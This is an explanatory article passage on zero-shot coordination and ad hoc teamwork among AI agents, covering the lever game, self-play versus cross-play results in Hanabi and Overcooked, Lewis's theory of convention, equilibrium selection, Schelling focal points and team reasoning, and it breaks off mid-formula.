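# Zero-shot coordination, conventions and ad hoc teamwork with unfamiliar partners

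## The problem of coordinating with a partner one has never met

Coordination with unfamiliar partners is a problem in game theory and artificial intelligence that arises when agents, human or artificial, share a goal and must act together without having trained together or agreed on anything. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow lane pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left, and otherwise collide. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which players gain by making matching or compatible choices and more than one such combination exists. Each safe combination is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing their choice alone. Because keeping right and keeping left are both equilibria, the concept of equilibrium alone does not determine which side a driver should take.

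AI researchers study the problem under two names, zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. A very small game is enough to show that the two differ, although some authors use the names interchangeably.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) presents a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff. Otherwise they receive nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers are unmarked, so the players can tell them apart only by their payoffs.

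A player who wants the full point has to guess which of nine identical levers the other will pull. If both choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. If both pull the one lever that differs, they earn 0.9 every time, roughly eight times as much. That lever is the better choice despite its lower reward because it is the only one that both players can single out.

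With *n* indistinguishable options that each pay *a*, random choice earns *a*/*n* on average, so a unique option is better whenever it pays more than that, even if that is much less than *a*. A tenth lever paying only 0.12 would still be better than choosing at random among the other nine. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a similar game in which three colours pay 12 and red pays 10. Randomising over the three earns 4 on average, so red is again the better choice.

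All this depends on the levers having no labels. If both players saw the levers lined up in the same order, both might choose the one at the end, and people often use cues like that.

### Policies, returns and the shared-reward model

The lever game lasts one move, and only the partner's choice is hidden from each player. Most tasks researchers study last longer, and each agent sees only part of what is happening. The standard model for these tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the world is in some state, and every agent receives its own observation of that state and chooses an action. The combined actions, along with some chance, determine the next state and a single reward for the whole team, so the agents have no conflict of interest.

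Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the model as a tuple:

(N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Oⁱ}, Ω, μ₀, R, γ)

N is the number of agents and S the set of states. Aⁱ and Oⁱ are the actions and observations available to agent i. P gives the probabilities of the next state, Ω those of the observations and μ₀ those of the starting state. R is the shared reward, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy πⁱ is a rule that gives agent i's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history it may have observed. A joint policy π contains one policy for each agent, and its return is the discounted reward that the team can expect when everyone follows it:

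J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the lever game, a policy assigns a probability to each lever. J is 1 when both players always pull the same full-value lever, 0.9 when both always pull the odd one, and 0 when they always pull different levers.

Finding the best joint policy is hard even for a single planner who chooses every agent's policy. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that the finite-horizon problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In practice, researchers mostly look for good approximate policies using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

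Meeting a stranger adds a different kind of difficulty. The best joint policies for the lever game are easy to find, but there are nine of them, and the players have no way to make sure they pick the same one.

### Self-play and cross-play

The usual way to train a cooperative team is self-play (SP), in which an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn jointly with it. The training algorithm searches for the joint policy with the highest J. On the lever game, both copies end up choosing the same one of the nine full-value levers and score a perfect 1. Which lever they choose depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Hu and colleagues point out that the odd lever is the only one a method of this type would never choose.

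To find out how such agents fare with strangers, researchers test together agents that they trained separately, which is cross-play (XP). For two joint policies π₁ and π₂ in a two-player game, Wolski and colleagues average over the two ways of seating the agents:

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

The superscript marks the seat, so that π₁² is the second player's policy from the first training run. With more runs the scores fill a table, the cross-play matrix, which works as a picture of who can play with whom. Suppose that four self-play runs on the lever game settle on levers A, B, C and B, where the letters are for the reader's benefit and the agents cannot see them:

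| First player from | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (B) | Run 3 (C) | Run 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 3 (C) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 (B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal are all perfect. Off the diagonal, almost every pairing fails, and runs 2 and 4 coordinate only by chance. Over many runs, the average cross-play score approaches 1/9, so the gap between self-play and cross-play approaches 8/9.

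A large gap may mean that agents depend on habits they share only with their training partners, but it can also have other causes. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) traced much of the gap in one popular test environment to agents that froze or went in circles in unfamiliar situations, rather than to incompatible ways of doing the task.

### Zero-shot coordination

Hu and colleagues framed zero-shot coordination (ZSC) as the question of which learning method designers should agree on when they cannot agree on the policies their agents will follow. In this setting, several firms build agents independently, and the agents will have to work together in tasks that nobody can specify yet. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different makers, which meet in new traffic situations every day.

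The aim is a training method whose independently trained agents coordinate at their first meeting. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Each designer trains a whole team with the agreed method and keeps only one agent, and the kept agents then play a single episode together. In the lever game, a method succeeds if every designer's agent chooses the odd lever. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, achieves this by training each agent with randomly relabelled versions of its partner.

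Agreeing on a method is hard to separate from agreeing on a policy. If two firms shared their code, their seed and a numbering of the levers, ordinary self-play would give them identical agents, so they would in effect have agreed on a policy. Hu and colleagues addressed this problem by assuming that designers share no labels for states, actions or observations. Treutlein and colleagues then showed that this assumption does not fully solve it. An optimal method for the label-free problem may still need an arbitrary rule, fixed in advance, for choosing among equally good policies, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude such arbitrary agreements.

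Their proposed fix is to let designers share high-level ideas about learning but no seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the difference between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and that this version of the problem is not straightforward to formalize. Later researchers have mostly accepted the vagueness. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) allow prior agreement on any learning rule that does not refer to a particular game. They show that the underlying problem persists in large language models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 failed when paired because they treated opposite signalling conventions as natural.

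### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork (AHT) is the older of the two problems. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced it with the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several bystanders who do not know one another rush to help. Some have no language in common, and nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training. They share a goal but have had no chance to plan.

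The challenge was to build one agent that works well with unfamiliar teammates. The designer controls only that agent and cannot change its teammates, perhaps because they are old programs that nobody can alter any more, or because another group wrote them. In the proposed test, the tester draws a competent team from a pool, removes one member at random and puts a candidate in its place. After many draws, the candidate whose teams have scored more is the better ad hoc teammate.

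Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, boil the setting down to three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over teammates, and a common objective, although teammates may have private aims that do not conflict with it. In the notation of *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, the goal is to maximise

J_AHT(πₑ) = E[ J(πₑ, π₋ₑ) ]

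Here πₑ is the policy of the ego agent, the agent being trained or tested, and π₋ₑ denotes its teammates' policies. The average runs over held-out partners, which the designer uses only for testing. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner.

The lever game shows how different this goal can be from the zero-shot one. Take a large pool of self-play agents, each fixed on one of the nine full-value levers. An ego agent that pulls the odd lever scores 0 with all of them. Treutlein and colleagues describe the best response as randomising evenly over the nine, though always pulling any one of them does as well if the pool is spread evenly. Either policy scores 1/9 on average, the most possible in a single round with such a pool. A zero-shot agent pulls the odd lever and scores 0.9 with partners designed for the same purpose, because they pull it too.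 Each agent would score 0 with the partners the other was designed for.

Suppose a share *q* of the partner pool chooses the odd lever and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The odd lever then earns 0.9*q* on average, and each of the others earns (1 − *q*)/9. These payoffs are equal at *q* = 1/9.1, so the odd lever becomes the best response once about 11 per cent of partners choose it. Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can therefore lead to the same action when the pool contains enough sensible partners.

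Hu and colleagues note that work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its teammates during the interaction, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to revise a policy. If the lever game repeats and the ego agent can see which lever its partner pulled, it can match a partner who always pulls the same lever and earn the full point in every round after the first.

Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" loosely. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), later work has extended the term to cover partners trained by other methods and human players, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork as Stone and colleagues described it. A "zero-shot" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the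 partners were.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence on these problems comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own.

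On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards of that kind in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and each discard restores one. If a played card does not fit on its stack, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25.

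There are too few hints to identify every useful card by colour and rank, so good teams infer more from a hint than its literal content, and strangers may infer different things. The game's colours are also interchangeable, like the identical levers, because swapping them doesn't change the rules.

Scores need careful interpretation. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but many studies, including Hu and colleagues', let it keep the points it had earned.

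Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. Most researchers use a simplified version that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Scores usually cover 400 timesteps, and a score of 200 means the pair delivered ten soups. Unlike Hanabi, the game has no fixed maximum score.

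The five standard kitchens make different demands:

- Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages places each cook better for some jobs than for others.
- Coordination Ring makes them travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can finish a dish alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards a less obvious plan, passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them round it.

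In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither needs information from the other. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to change this. It restricts the cooks' views, and only one of them may be able to see the recipe.

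## What conventions are and how self-play learns arbitrary ones

When only one cook in an OvercookedV2 kitchen can see the recipe, that cook has to tell the other what to make, and almost any signal will work if both interpret it the same way. A settled use of such a signal is a convention, a regularity that solves a coordination problem although another would have worked as well. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to explain in *Convention* (1969) how the meanings of words could be conventional when people could not have agreed on the first ones without already having a language.

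### Lewis's account

Local telephone calls in Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut out without warning after three minutes. Both people wanted to reconnect, which required one to call while the other waited. If both called, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents soon got into the habit of having the original caller call back. This habit lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs ended.

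The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's full definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if these conditions hold:

- Everyone conforms to it. In Oberlin, original callers call back and the people they called wait. (Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.)
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform. The caller redials because they expect the other person to be waiting.
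- People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Both want to go on talking, and neither minds much who dials.
- Provided that at least all but one conform, everyone would rather that the last person did too.
- Some alternative would have had the same support if people had adopted it, and nobody could follow both rules at once. The called party could have called back, or the older of the two.
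- All of this is common knowledge in the population.

A convention is more than an equilibrium because the people who follow it also want others to follow it. Lewis imagines people who want to dress like the majority but would also enjoy having a few oddly dressed people to sneer at. If they all dress alike, they are in equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing clothes. But Lewis does not count their habit as a convention, because many of them wish somebody else would dress differently.

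He explained the persistence of conventions by precedent. The first time a call was cut off, two residents might have restored it by luck. The next time, each has some reason to repeat what worked and to expect the other to do the same. Each success adds another precedent, so the regularity continues however it began.

A single precedent can be ambiguous, however. Suppose Ann rang Bob yesterday, the line dropped, and Ann called back. Today Bob rings Ann and the line drops again. Yesterday's call fits both "Ann calls back" and "the original caller calls back", but today Ann would call back under the first rule and Bob under the second. More cases, with different people making the original call, would show which rule applies. Even then, Lewis admits, precedent works only because people mostly notice the same analogies, since any action resembles past ones under some description. The economist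 Robert Sugden later used this point to argue against theories in which players learn a convention from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that players must already share standards for extending a pattern, which is itself a coordination problem.

### Does a convention need common knowledge?

Common knowledge seems the hardest condition to meet. A fact is usually called common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reports the objection that no mind can hold an infinite series of thoughts about other people's thoughts. Lewis believed that people rarely form expectations about expectations beyond about the fourth level.

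Lewis's definition avoids much of the difficulty because it concerns reasons to believe, which people can have without thinking them through. It requires a state of affairs, the "basis", that everyone has reason to believe holds. The basis must also give everyone reason to believe both that everyone else has that same reason and that the fact in question is true. In Oberlin, the basis might be the residents' long experience of restored calls. If people also share background information and standards of inference, an endless chain of reasons follows, but nobody has to think through each one. Vromen points out that Lewis left one step of this argument unproved, so later versions have had to add assumptions to complete it. Lewis came to regret the name "common knowledge" because what people have reason to believe may be false.

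Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, test this reply on a harder case, which the philosopher Harvey Lederman devised. Two contestants can see each other and a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast is too short, pays $100. Nobody judges height exactly, so suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one contestant, then for all they know it looks 290 cm tall to the other, who would then have to allow that it looks 280 cm tall to the first. After twenty steps the chain reaches 100 cm. So even if both contestants reason perfectly, they lack common knowledge, in the usual sense, that the mast is tall enough, although this seems completely public.

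Bozdag and Roy answer that a person can have good reason to believe something without ruling out every alternative. Each contestant has reason to believe that the mast is tall enough, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on at every level. Their argument shows that these reasons are compatible with the remote possibilities in Lederman's chain. It does not show that the contestants have the basis Lewis required, because Bozdag and Roy assume that a clear view of the stage provides one. Still, the case weakens the objection considerably, because failing to reach infinitely many levels of knowledge need not prevent people from sharing a convention.

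### Which equilibrium do players reach?

Lewis's account explains why a convention lasts better than it explains which of several equilibria people reach in the first place. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Sometimes the payoffs help. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. A hare is worth 3 and one hunter can catch it alone. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, but only if both go after it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the hunter whose choices label the rows:

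| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives both players more than the hare equilibrium does, but hunting stag is also risky. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag is worth 4*p* on average and hare is worth 3, so stag is better only when *p* is above 75 per cent. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from stag and should hunt hare.

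Hare is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten measured risk dominance by multiplying the losses each player would suffer by abandoning an equilibrium alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, and here the products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare. When risk dominance and payoff dominance conflict, as they do here, their theory gives priority to payoff dominance.

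Lewis had already noticed that how confident a player must be in the others' choices depends on the payoffs. In one of his games, two players get 3 each if both choose the first option and 1 each if both choose the second. A player who chooses the first option alone loses 26, so trying it requires more than 90 per cent confidence that the other player will choose it too. Lewis would also keep his $10 in an imagined case where a millionaire promises to share out a fortune if each of a thousand men sends in $10, but keeps the money if even one of them does not.

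Other theorists attribute the selection of a convention to history and chance. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied a population that plays the same game repeatedly. Players nearly always make the best reply to what the others have been doing, but occasionally make mistakes. *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), by H. Peyton Young, has a similar model in which players see only a sample of recent play.

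If 100 hunters all hunt stag and 26 of them switch to hare at about the same time, fewer than 75 per cent still hunt stag, and the rest do better to switch as well. If all 100 start by hunting hare, 76 have to switch to stag before the others will follow. When mistakes are rare, 76 simultaneous mistakes are far less likely than 26. Both papers proved that in games like this one, as the rate of mistakes approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time in the long run at the risk-dominant equilibrium. But in a large population, the wait for enough simultaneous mistakes can outlast any period of practical interest, and until then the group stays where it began.

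None of this helps when the equilibria are symmetric. For example, two people are choosing between restaurants A and B, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Neither restaurant is payoff-dominant, and choosing either one makes sense only if the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to go there. No rule based only on the payoffs can favour A. Swapping the restaurants' names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a rule that picked A before the swap would have to pick A after it, even though A is now the other restaurant. The rule must therefore give both restaurants the same probability. Harsanyi and Selten's theory does this, and two people who followed it would meet half the time.

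People do better because they draw on something besides the payoffs, which may be a shared precedent or an option that stands out to them both. The residents of Oberlin, for example, could use the fact that one party had made the original call. In the models with mistakes, a population leaves either of two symmetric equilibria equally easily, so in the long run it spends half its time in each. At any given moment it is probably settled in one of them, and which one depends only on its history.

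Players may not need to reason about each other for this to happen. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied games in which one player sends signals and another acts on them. He used a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that do better than average spread. In some of these games, the population almost always arrives at a working code, and the initial mix of strategies determines which one. Skyrms calls the selection "a matter of chance, not of salience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which small groups of people playing signalling games behaved much as the model predicts.

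### How self-play settles on a private code

*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, although most philosophers have treated them as something only groups have. Its example is Kate, who takes a pill during the night and cannot remember in the morning whether she has done so. She starts tipping over the bottle after taking the pill, as a signal to herself in the morning. An upright bottle could equally well have meant "taken", but the code works because the same person sends and reads the signal.

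Self-play has much the same structure, since a single learning process shapes both the sender and the receiver. A small version of Hanabi shows how the code forms. One player holds a card that is equally likely to be playable or useless. The other player sees which it is and hints either red or blue, though the colours have nothing to do with the card. The first player then plays or discards the card, and the team earns 1 for playing a playable card or discarding a useless one, and 0 otherwise.

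Let *s* be the probability that the sender hints red when the card is playable, minus the probability of hinting red when it is useless. Let *r* be the probability that the receiver plays the card after a red hint, minus the probability of playing it after a blue one. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the expected reward works out as

J = ½(1 + *sr*)

At the start of training the policies are close to random, so the team succeeds about half the time and *s* and *r* are near 0, though they are unlikely to be exactly 0. Suppose the sender hints red for 52 per cent of playable cards and 48 per cent of useless ones, and the receiver plays 51 per cent of cards after red and 49 per cent after blue. Then *s* is 0.04, *r* is 0.02, and the expected reward is 0.5004. This tiny advantage over chance gives learning a direction. Because *r* is positive, the team's expected reward rises if the sender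 hints red more often for playable cards. As *s* grows, the receiver gains more from treating red as "play", which in turn increases the sender's incentive to hint red for playable cards.

The process ends with *s* = *r* = 1 and a perfect score. If both numbers had started slightly negative, it would have ended with *s* = *r* = −1, where red means "discard" and the score is also perfect. If they start with opposite signs and both players learn at the same rate, the outcome depends on which number has the larger absolute value.

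Once a code is in place, neither player can improve the score by changing it alone. If the sender swaps the colours while the receiver keeps the old meanings, the score drops from 1 to 0. Bard and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in full Hanabi, where the value of a hint depends on the partner's whole scheme for interpreting hints. Reinforcement learning agents usually explore by trying a different action now and then, which can make a better code look worse than it is because the partner still reads the new hint in the old way.

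Agents from two separate training runs score 1 together if both runs settled on the same code. If the codes are opposite, *sr* is −1 and they score 0. Each case is equally likely, so the average is ½, which is what two agents hinting and playing at random would earn. The mismatch gets worse with more signals. Ten signals can stand for ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, and two codes chosen at random agree on an average of one meaning in ten.

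The seed plays the same role as shared precedent in Lewis's account. It determines the first small imbalances and the experiments that follow, and everything the two partners later learn builds on that common history. Separate runs don't share such a history. It is as if a second town had adopted the rule that the called party calls back. Each town's rule would work for calls within that town but fail for calls between the two. If someone in Oberlin rang the second town and the line dropped, both would call back, and if the call came from the other direction, both would wait.

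Lewis's full definition of a convention requires people to know that an alternative was possible. It is doubtful that trained agents meet this requirement, since nothing in their training requires them to know that another code was possible. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected to the requirement for people as well. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional because they could have learned another that served them equally well. The red and blue code is also a convention by this looser standard.

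### The collapse in Hanabi

Bard and colleagues found such codes when they trained agents on the full game. Their Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, averaged 22.73 points out of 25 in its best two-player run, close to the 22.99 of the best hand-written program they tested. Runs with similar scores learned very different conventions. One agent used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another used different colours to indicate which card its partner should play.

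Bard and colleagues tested how agents play with unfamiliar partners by pairing ten of the best independently trained ACHA agents and one agent trained with another algorithm, Rainbow. Every pairing played 1,000 games. The agents averaged 20 points or more when paired with themselves. Their scores dropped sharply with other partners, and some scored almost nothing with any partner but themselves. Under the published scoring rule, which the study followed, a score near zero means that nearly every game ended with the loss of all three lives. The researchers also tried to pair ACHA with the hand-written program SmartBot, but SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that its code assumed nobody would make. Simple repairs produced a score of zero.

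Separate self-play runs do not always learn different conventions. Rainbow runs learned nearly identical strategies, mostly using rank hints to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that this happened because Rainbow had no memory beyond the last action, which left far fewer possible codes, and because its heavy early exploration may have brought all the runs to much the same starting point. The strategies were somewhat weaker, with a best two-player score of 20.64, although Rainbow also had far less training than ACHA.

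A stronger agent showed an even larger gap. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. Leaving out the worst agent raised the second average only to 3.02. Even these low scores come from the more lenient way of scoring lost games.

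In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second card". Both meanings go far beyond the hint's literal content, and since the colours are interchangeable, nothing in the rules connects the fifth one with either position. The partner therefore keeps a card it should have thrown away and plays one that may not fit, which would lose a life.

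Differences in seed may not fully explain the fall to 2.52, because the SAD agents also differed in network design. Hu and colleagues also tested an earlier self-play agent, chosen for its good cross-play score, which averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. They also trained a version of SAD with an extra task, predicting whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown. It averaged 17.65 in cross-play, with the same variety of designs and seeds as the original SAD agents. Hu and colleagues think the extra task encouraged agents to act on the literal information in hints, which would make the score depend less on a private code.

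## Focal points, salience and team reasoning

Human strangers, like agents from separate training runs, have no shared history, but they often coordinate by looking for an option that stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling described such options, known as focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Economists and philosophers still disagree about how people find them.

### Schelling's questions

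Schelling put a series of coordination problems to an informal sample of people. In one, they had to meet someone in New York City without an agreed place or any way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all said noon when asked for a time. Schelling also asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, and 36 of 42 named heads.

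Meeting at Grand Central is no more rewarding than meeting at a library, so the payoffs can't explain why Schelling's respondents favored it. Schelling concluded that people can often coordinate their expectations if each knows that the other is trying to do the same. They look for a clue in the situation that singles out one option. Which clues work depends on who the people are and what they know about each other. Schelling's respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, and he suspected that this influenced their answers about New York.

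### Picking and matching

People who name heads to match a partner may only be naming the side that comes to mind first. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) examined this by comparing people who picked freely with people who were trying to match. An option has primary salience if people tend to pick it when nothing depends on their choice. It has secondary salience if players choose it because they expect others to pick it, which is roughly how Lewis thought salience worked. Schelling salience instead comes from looking for a rule that would lead both players to the same option if both followed it.

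People trying to match a partner's answer sometimes chose differently from people answering freely. When asked for a positive integer, they tended to choose 1, which was not the most common choice among people who could name any number they liked. A player guessing at other people's favourite numbers would not choose 1, but a player following a rule such as "take the first one" would. On many other questions, secondary salience (choosing what others seem likely to pick freely) explained the answers well enough.

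Mehta and colleagues measured success by the chance that two people drawn at random from a group had made the same choice. If *N* people take part and *mⱼ* of them choose option *j*, this chance is

c = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

For Schelling's 36 heads and 6 tails, c is about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random choice.

### When the players want different outcomes

Schelling believed that focal points would also work when players disagreed about which outcome was best. "Beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal," he wrote. In another of his games, player A got $3 and player B got $2 if both named heads, and the amounts were reversed if both named tails. 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, so most Bs gave up the chance of an extra dollar. But a randomly paired A and B would have matched only 58 per cent of the time.

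In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found a much sharper drop. Their players chose between X and Y. When a match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, and the chance of a match was 64 per cent. In another version, a match on X paid the first player $5 and the second $6, and a match on Y paid the reverse. Only 33 per cent of first players chose X, compared with 61 per cent of second players, and the chance of a match fell to 46 per cent. In some games, a payoff difference of 2 per cent was enough to make players match less often than if they had chosen at random.

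The researchers explained this with level-k reasoning, which assumes that players think only a limited number of steps ahead. Level-0 players choose without considering what others will do. Level-1 players make the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players make the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, players reply to a mixture of all the levels below their own.

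Crawford and colleagues assumed that level-0 players choose the option that could pay them more and use the labels only to break ties. With equal payoffs, level 0 picks X because of its label, and every higher level does the same. With unequal payoffs, a level-0 first player picks Y and a level-0 second player picks X. At level 1, each player picks what a level-0 partner would pick, so the first player picks X and the second picks Y. At level 2 they switch back. Two players therefore match only if one's level is odd and the other's is even, so players at the same level never match.

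In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the comparison with the labels A and B to find out whether larger sums would make people think harder about the labels. Each of 288 students in Norwich made a single choice.

| Stakes | Equal payoffs for a match | Chance of a match | Unequal payoffs for a match | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
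| Low | £0.50 each | 74.6% | £0.50 and £0.60 | 49.7% |
| Medium | £5 each | 71.6% | £5 and £6 | 50.0% |
| High | £15 each | 95.8% | £15 and £18 | 49.7% |

With £15 each at stake, 47 of 48 students chose A. But when one player stood to gain more from A and the other from B, the labels did not detectably improve coordination at any of the three stake levels.

Other experiments show that a focal point can still help players coordinate when their interests conflict. Crawford and colleagues also used games with three slices of pie, one of them in a different colour. In one game, the odd slice paid each player $5, while each of the other two paid $6 to one player and $5 to the other. Ninety per cent of players chose the odd slice, a result that Crawford and colleagues' level-k model cannot explain.

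Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, had players claim discs on a table, and neither earned anything if both claimed the same disc. In such games, players coordinate better when one disc lies nearer to each of them, even if each would earn more from the farther disc, though closeness helps less then than when their interests agree. Isoni and colleagues expected closeness to help as much again if players did not know each other's payoffs. It helped very little when players knew only their own payoffs. It helped more when they knew neither player's exact payoffs, but still less than in games without conflict.

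The shared reward in a Dec-POMDP rules out this difficulty by assumption. Systems that serve different owners may face it.

### The Hi-Lo game

In a Hi-Lo game, two players whose interests don't conflict each choose High or Low. They get 10 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but it is surprisingly hard to say why a rational player should.

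Suppose a player thinks the other will choose High with probability *p*. High is then worth 10*p* on average and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better even if *p* is only slightly above 1/11. But the other player has a reason to choose High only if they expect the first player to choose it with a probability above 1/11, which depends in turn on what the first player expects. The reasoning is therefore circular. Two perfectly rational players who each expected the other to choose Low would both choose Low, and each would be making the best reply.

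Harsanyi and Selten's principle of payoff dominance selects High, but Bardsley and Ule (2017) argue in *Focal points revisited* that it merely stipulates this choice. Best-reply reasoning does not explain why players should expect one another to follow the principle.

Level-k reasoning avoids this circularity by starting with a player who chooses at random. With such a partner, High is worth 5 on average and Low is worth 0.5, so a level-1 player chooses High, and so do players at higher levels. The economist Herbert Gintis reached the same answer by assuming that players who have no idea what a partner will do treat each of the partner's options as equally likely. The weakness of both explanations is that the partner is not choosing at random, and a player who worked through the argument would know it.

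### Asking "what should we do?"

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a different solution, which they called team reasoning. A player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will probably do?" Of the four possible combinations of choices in the Hi-Lo game, both choosing High is the best for the pair, so each player does their part by choosing High. Neither has to predict the other's choice first, so they avoid the circular reasoning.

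In Bacharach's version, the players rank outcomes by a group utility that rises with either player's payoff and treats both players alike. This covers games where the players' payoffs differ, but they must then agree on how to weigh one player's gain against the other's.

Team reasoning is controversial among economists because they usually explain behaviour through what each individual wants and believes. It can also be risky, since in the stag hunt a team reasoner hunts stag even when their partner is likely to hunt hare. In some versions of the theory, team reasoners therefore allow for partners who may reason differently.

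Most supporters of team reasoning also think that people reason this way only when they identify with the group. There is some evidence for this link. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) found a relationship between how closely people identified with those they were trying to match and how well they coordinated.

### What the players notice

Neither theory explains how players come to see one option as special. Bacharach's variable frame theory (1993) addresses this by making a player's options depend on which features the player notices.

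Imagine ten wooden blocks that look alike except that one has a wavy grain. Two players win if they choose the same block, and they have no shared way to refer to the blocks' positions. Someone who notices the grain can choose "the wavy one", while someone who misses it can only pick a block at random. If a partner notices the grain with probability *v* and then chooses the wavy block, choosing that block succeeds with probability

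v + (1 − v)/10

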